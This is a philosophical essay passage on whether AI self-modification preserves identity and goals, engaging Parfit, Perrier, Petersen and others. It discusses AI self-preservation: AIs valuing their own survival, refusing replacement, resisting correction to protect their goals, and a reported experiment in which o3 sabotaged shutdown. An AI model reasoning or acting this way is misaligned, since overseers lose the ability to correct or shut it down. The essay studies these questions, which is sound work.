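The lack of a clear boundary could also hide the loss from the AI. Suppose the drifting AI becomes 2% more productive every day. By day 50 it gives only half its effort to paperclips but is 2.7 times as productive, so it makes about 35% more of them than at the start. Its paperclip output stays above the original level until day 79 and reaches zero on day 100. The original AI would have wanted the process to stop around day 50, but the version running by then cares about stamps as much as paperclips and may see no reason to stop.

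### Whether the pace of replacement matters

People who hope to move their minds to computers face a similar choice. As Chalmers (2014) describes in *Mind Uploading*, they could replace the parts of the brain gradually, or scan the brain and load the result into a computer. Many people find gradual replacement less frightening because there is no point at which one person seems to end and another begins.

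Some philosophers argue that replacing a mind gradually preserves its identity no better than replacing it all at once. Replacing every neuron in a second would amount to scanning and copying the brain, and it is hard to say what spreading the same replacement over a year would preserve. The argument also applies to an AI that could replace 10% of itself a day for ten days, or everything in one night. The overnight change would be almost the same as building a successor and switching off the original. If the pace makes no difference to identity, neither does the choice between improving in place and building a successor with the same memories and goals.

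Pace still matters in practice, because an AI that changes slowly has many more chances to notice that its goals are drifting than one that changes overnight.

### Perrier's case that self-modification undermines identity

*Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) draws the more drastic conclusion that an AI able to modify everything about itself has no unconditional identity over time, and counts as the same system only relative to what an observer chooses to treat as fixed. If that were right, the reply from self-improvement would face a serious problem, because there might be nothing definite for the AI to preserve.

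The argument represents a system's states as vectors and its activities as operators, which turn one vector into another. An update operator *U* changes the system, a difference operator *D* distinguishes its parts, and a third operator builds the system's description of itself from those differences. A criterion of identity is a *projector*, an operator that picks out some of the system's possible states. An operator preserves the criterion if the two *commute*, meaning that applying them in either order gives the same result.

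In *weak* self-modification, at least one criterion of identity commutes with all three operators. In *strong* self-modification, the update does not commute with any of the parts that *D* distinguishes, and Perrier concludes that no criterion of identity is then available in general. Perrier's main support is a proof that any criterion that commutes with both *U* and *D* must also commute with *UD* − *DU*, a requirement Perrier presents as an additional restriction.

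But this restriction excludes nothing, because a criterion that commutes with *U* and with *D* also commutes with anything built by multiplying and subtracting them. An identity can survive strong self-modification. For example, a system might have four parts and an update that swaps part 1 with part 2 and part 3 with part 4. The update moves every part, so the modification is strong by Perrier's definition. Yet parts 1 and 2 remain a pair, and a criterion that picks out the pair commutes with both operators. If the system's self-description only lists its parts, the criterion commutes with that as well. An AI might similarly change every component that stores its goal without changing the goal.

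The argument also relies too much on what an AI is able to do. Perrier holds that a superintelligence must be able to modify every component of itself, but an agent with a reason to protect its goals can choose not to modify them. Perrier accepts that existing self-modifying systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, leave something fixed. The paper's distinction between weak and strong self-modification is still useful, because the reply from self-improvement requires only the weak kind, in which a dominant AI can rewrite everything except its final goal.

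### Why the AI might not care about identity

Several writers on AI think they can ignore this question. In a footnote to his argument that AIs would fear retraining, Salib sets Ship-of-Theseus problems aside because he is concerned with the preservation of goals, not metaphysical identity. If the retrained AI would work against the original's goals, the original should refuse the training, whether or not the two count as the same AI. In another footnote, he writes that an AI that had solved alignment might still become obsolete, but that it "might accept replacement gladly" if the new system were perfectly aligned with its highest priorities.

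In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares take a similar view of counting AIs. They treat copies that work towards the same end as parts of one AI, partly to keep their explanation simple. They suspect that whether the copies are one AI or many is more a question of words than of substance, because AIs are not evolved organisms with clear boundaries between individuals.

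Their test concerns machines that run at the same time, but it could also apply to earlier and later versions of one AI. Suppose a backup of the original AI were started next to its latest version. The two would cooperate after steady replacement or new construction, since both would want only paperclips, but after drifting replacement they would compete for every factory.

Parfit gives an independent reason to think that identity is not what matters. If someone divided into two people, each with all of that person's memories and character, the original couldn't be numerically identical to both, because they are two people and the original was one. There would also be no reason to pick one over the other. Yet *What Matters in Survival* explains that the original's relation to each of them would contain everything that matters in survival, so dividing need not be as bad as dying. An AI divides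 in this way whenever it makes a copy of itself.

Parfit (1982) traces the disagreement to two views of personal identity. On the Simple View, being the same person is a further fact, separate from any continuity of memory, character or body. On the Complex View, it consists in those continuities, much as the identity of a ship or a nation consists in facts about its parts and history. If the Complex View is true of AIs, someone who knows exactly what changed during the hundred days knows everything there is to know. Whether the final version is "really" the first one would be a question about how to describe what happened.

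Parfit's conclusion still differs from a paperclip maximiser's view. Relation R includes memories and character, so a person who cared about it would take little comfort in a stranger who happened to share their ambitions. The paperclip maximiser cares about memories only if they help make paperclips.

### A dilemma for both sides

If identity doesn't matter to the AI, its situation after any series of upgrades depends on what happened to its goals:

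1. The latest version either has the original goals or has different ones.
2. If it has the original goals, the earlier AI loses little by giving way to it, and needs no protection from it.
3. If it has different goals, then an agent that wants something else holds all the power, and the original goals depend on its restraint. The obsolescence argument describes exactly this risk.
4. So it makes no difference whether the AI improved itself in place or built a successor.

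The reply can fail even though the AI never hands over to a separate system, since a self-modifying AI with drifting goals is no safer than one that builds a badly aligned successor. But the obsolescence argument needs more than the fact that better AIs will keep appearing, because a thousand models could replace one another without ever leaving an AI in need of protection, as long as each passed on its goals intact.

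An AI's goals can drift by degrees, so dividing them into kept and lost is too simple. An AI that expects its later versions to give 95% of their effort to its goal risks little by upgrading. But small losses add up, and over many upgrades they could leave little of the original goal.

### An AI that values its own existence or property

The claim that an AI loses little if its goals survive depends on the goals. It is true of an AI that wants there to be more paperclips, no matter who makes them. But goals can also be *indexical*, meaning that they refer to whoever holds them. In an example from Arbel and colleagues, someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro doesn't achieve that goal when a friend climbs it. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise want to be the one who helps the user, and not just want the user to get help.

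An AI could also have its own survival as a final goal, and training might produce such a goal by accident. Bostrom notes that designers could instead build an AI that placed no final value on its survival.

Suppose an AI can make 100 tonnes of paperclips if it continues as it is, or hand over to a successor that would make 1,000. If it cares only about paperclips, it hands over. If it also values its own existence as much as 500 tonnes of paperclips, staying is worth 600 and handing over is worth 1,000, so it still hands over. If it values its existence at 1,000 tonnes, staying is worth 1,100, so it refuses. But suppose it could instead be upgraded in place to make 1,000 tonnes itself. If it counts the upgraded version as itself, the upgrade is worth 2,000, so it accepts.

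For an AI that aims to survive, improving itself in place is different from building a successor, but where one becomes the other depends on what its goal counts as survival. One AI's goal might require unbroken operation, another's might require keeping its memories, and a third's might be met by an inactive stored copy. Training may never have settled this, because an AI that has never faced a choice between a gradual upgrade and an exact copy may have no definite preference between them.

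Some evidence suggests that current models respond to such differences. Arbel and colleagues describe Palisade Research experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers added that the machine held the only copy of the model, which would never run again, resistance increased among models that already resisted. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. However, the effect was fairly small, and the experiments don't show that any model values its survival for its own sake. A model may resist because it has a task to finish, or because its training data contains many stories about machines that don't want to die.

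An AI's concern for its own share of resources would have similar effects. Suppose an AI owns 60% of the world's computing capacity and wants to own as much as possible. Splitting into two independent copies with equal shares would leave each with 30%, and handing everything to a successor with the same selfish goal would leave the original with nothing. Such an AI would want outdated AIs to keep their property even if every later AI had the same kind of goal.

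The obsolescence argument therefore works best for selfish AIs. The analogy with human pensions also assumes selfishness, since people want an income in their own old age, and few would be satisfied if the money went to a younger person with the same tastes. Salib expects self-referential goals to be common in trained AIs, which would strengthen the argument. But a selfish AI that counts gradual upgrades as survival can still try to escape obsolescence by improving itself in place. It then needs all the conditions the reply lists and must also keep control of every copy it makes.

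### What would protect an AI against drift

According to the other half of the dilemma, an AI whose goals may drift faces the danger described in the obsolescence argument. The danger is similar, but the same rule might not help. In Barnett's picture, a newer AI might take property from an older one that still exists and can object. The drifting paperclip maximiser takes nothing from anyone. Its factories gradually pass from an owner that wants paperclips to one that wants stamps, and a court could see the same owner throughout.

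Arbel and colleagues propose letting AIs run "algorithmic corporations", legal entities that belong to humans but hold property and make contracts in their own names. Like an ordinary company, such a corporation would continue to exist after every part of it had changed. A manager with different goals could take the corporation's resources from within, so Arbel and colleagues expect the AIs in charge to run audits and test new subagents. They expect careless corporations to run out of money. But secure property rights, which protect a corporation against outsiders, don't stop new managers from changing its goals.

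An AI that feared drift would need a different rule, under which each version sets aside something for the goals of the versions before it. This could work like Hammond's pension game, with each version as a generation. The stamp-loving version might give a tenth of its resources to paperclips. If the next version saw this and expected to drift in turn, it might set aside a tenth of its own for stamps. But the early versions might prefer the more direct method of building a separate paperclip factory with its own resources and leaving an archived copy of themselves to guard it.

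Neither method protects humans. An AI could respect its own earlier goals and still take everything that people owned. Drift gives the AI a reason to want protection, but that protection would cover humans only if the AI counted them among its own earlier versions.

### Petersen's thread back to human designers

The philosopher Steve Petersen argues that gradual self-modification might count as succession. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) argues from principles Bostrom accepts that a superintelligence could turn out ethical without anyone programming it to be. He uses "successor" for any future self or descendant in the same teleological thread, and "predecessor" for any past self or ancestor. This use of "successor" is broader than one that covers only separate systems, and it deliberately ignores the difference between upgrading and replacing.

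His argument begins with the problem that the words "maximise paperclips" don't settle what counts as a paperclip. A stored copy of the goal has the same problem. It's unclear whether a clip counts if it is so flimsy that it would snap at once, or if it will never hold any paper because the AI has used up all the paper and all the people. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so the AI must learn what its final goal is.

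An AI that revises its final goal seems to face a problem that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma, after the philosopher David Hume. If the AI revises the goal for a reason, it must be judging the goal by some further standard, which seems to have been its real final goal all along. If it revises the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen answers that an agent can make a vague goal more specific by looking for *coherence*, the arrangement in which its goals and its beliefs about the world fit together best. He thinks people do this all the time. When Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, we could say that he has a new final goal or that he has found a better way to be happy, and there is no sharp line between the two descriptions.

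Coherence also has to extend over time. Petersen uses the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who doesn't care about any pain she will feel on a future Tuesday. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. But she knows she will be horrified on the day and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. She looks more like two people in conflict than one person with an odd preference. Petersen suggests that someone who pictures a future self with fundamentally different final goals is arguably picturing a different person. On that view, the drifting AI has been succeeded, even though its history is unbroken.

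The remaining steps take the thread back to humans:

1. An AI that plans coherently will direct its future selves towards its goals.
2. Software can copy and divide itself so easily that no sharp line separates a future self from a descendant. The AI will treat both as parts of its thread.
3. The AI will see that its own predecessors directed it towards their goals in the same way.
4. Its human designers are among those predecessors, and the fact that they are made of carbon makes no difference.
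5. So when the AI works out what its goal is, it must look at what the designers wanted. They wanted paperclips that people could use, so it has to leave people alive to use them.

One objection is that a mad scientist might have designed the AI to turn her former boss into paperclips. Petersen replies that the scientist belongs to larger threads too, and that the AI will find no sharp line between her goals and those of other humans. Those goals conflict, but the AI already has to reconcile conflicting considerations of its own, and it can treat human conflicts the same way. He thinks ethical reasoning is plausibly just the search for the most coherent combination of everyone's goals.

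If this is right, an AI would respect human goals even if it did not fear becoming weak one day. The possibility of self-improvement would not undermine that respect, since an AI that was never superseded would still have had human designers.

Petersen makes an exception for the case where programmers could specify a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy, shape and range of sizes, because the AI might then not need to learn its goal. He is inclined to doubt that such a simple goal could support a superintelligence, but he isn't sure, and if it could, "we would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, because every step in his argument has to hold. For example, six independent steps with an 82% chance each would all hold about 30% of the time. He adds that a 70% chance of being wrong is a good reason to be cautious.

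### Objections to the backward step

The weakest step in the argument is the one from directing one's successors to obeying one's predecessors. Goal-content integrity gives an AI a reason to shape its later versions, but not to obey its earlier ones. Those versions have already acted, and adopting their goals does not advance the AI's own goals unless it already wants what they wanted.

Salib points out that learning about natural selection has not made people put having descendants above their other goals. Petersen could answer that natural selection never intended anything, whereas an AI's designers have intentions that it could consult. But parents have intentions for their children too, and grown children often choose a different life even though they understand what their parents wanted.

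His argument is stronger while the AI is still working out what its goal is. A system unsure whether flimsy clips count could reasonably treat its designers' purposes as evidence, but only if its goal already depends on what they meant. If its goal depends only on what the word "paperclip" means, it could study dictionaries instead. Once it has settled on an answer, it no longer needs that evidence, and goal-content integrity gives it a reason to resist correction if the answer is wrong.

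Petersen also discusses an objection based on the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's view that the distinction between individuals is real and fundamental. On this view, a sacrifice for my future self differs from a sacrifice for a stranger because I get the benefit back only in the first case. Petersen answers that software that can be duplicated has no such clear boundaries between individuals. But that doesn't blur the boundary between an AI and a human, who may share almost nothing, whereas two copies of an AI may share every memory and goal.

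The other objection comes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who argued that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could seek to maximise suffering. Petersen accepts that coherence alone might not make an agent ethical, and also relies on the AI's beliefs about threads. But those beliefs are about how the AI's goals arose, not how much weight to give anyone else's, so a coherent Caligula could hold them and still want others to suffer.

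His exception for simple goals also makes it harder to use his argument against the reply from self-improvement. An AI with a short, exact goal written into its code could most easily keep that goal through every upgrade and prove that it had. It would not need to learn its goal, so it would not need to ask what its designers had wanted.
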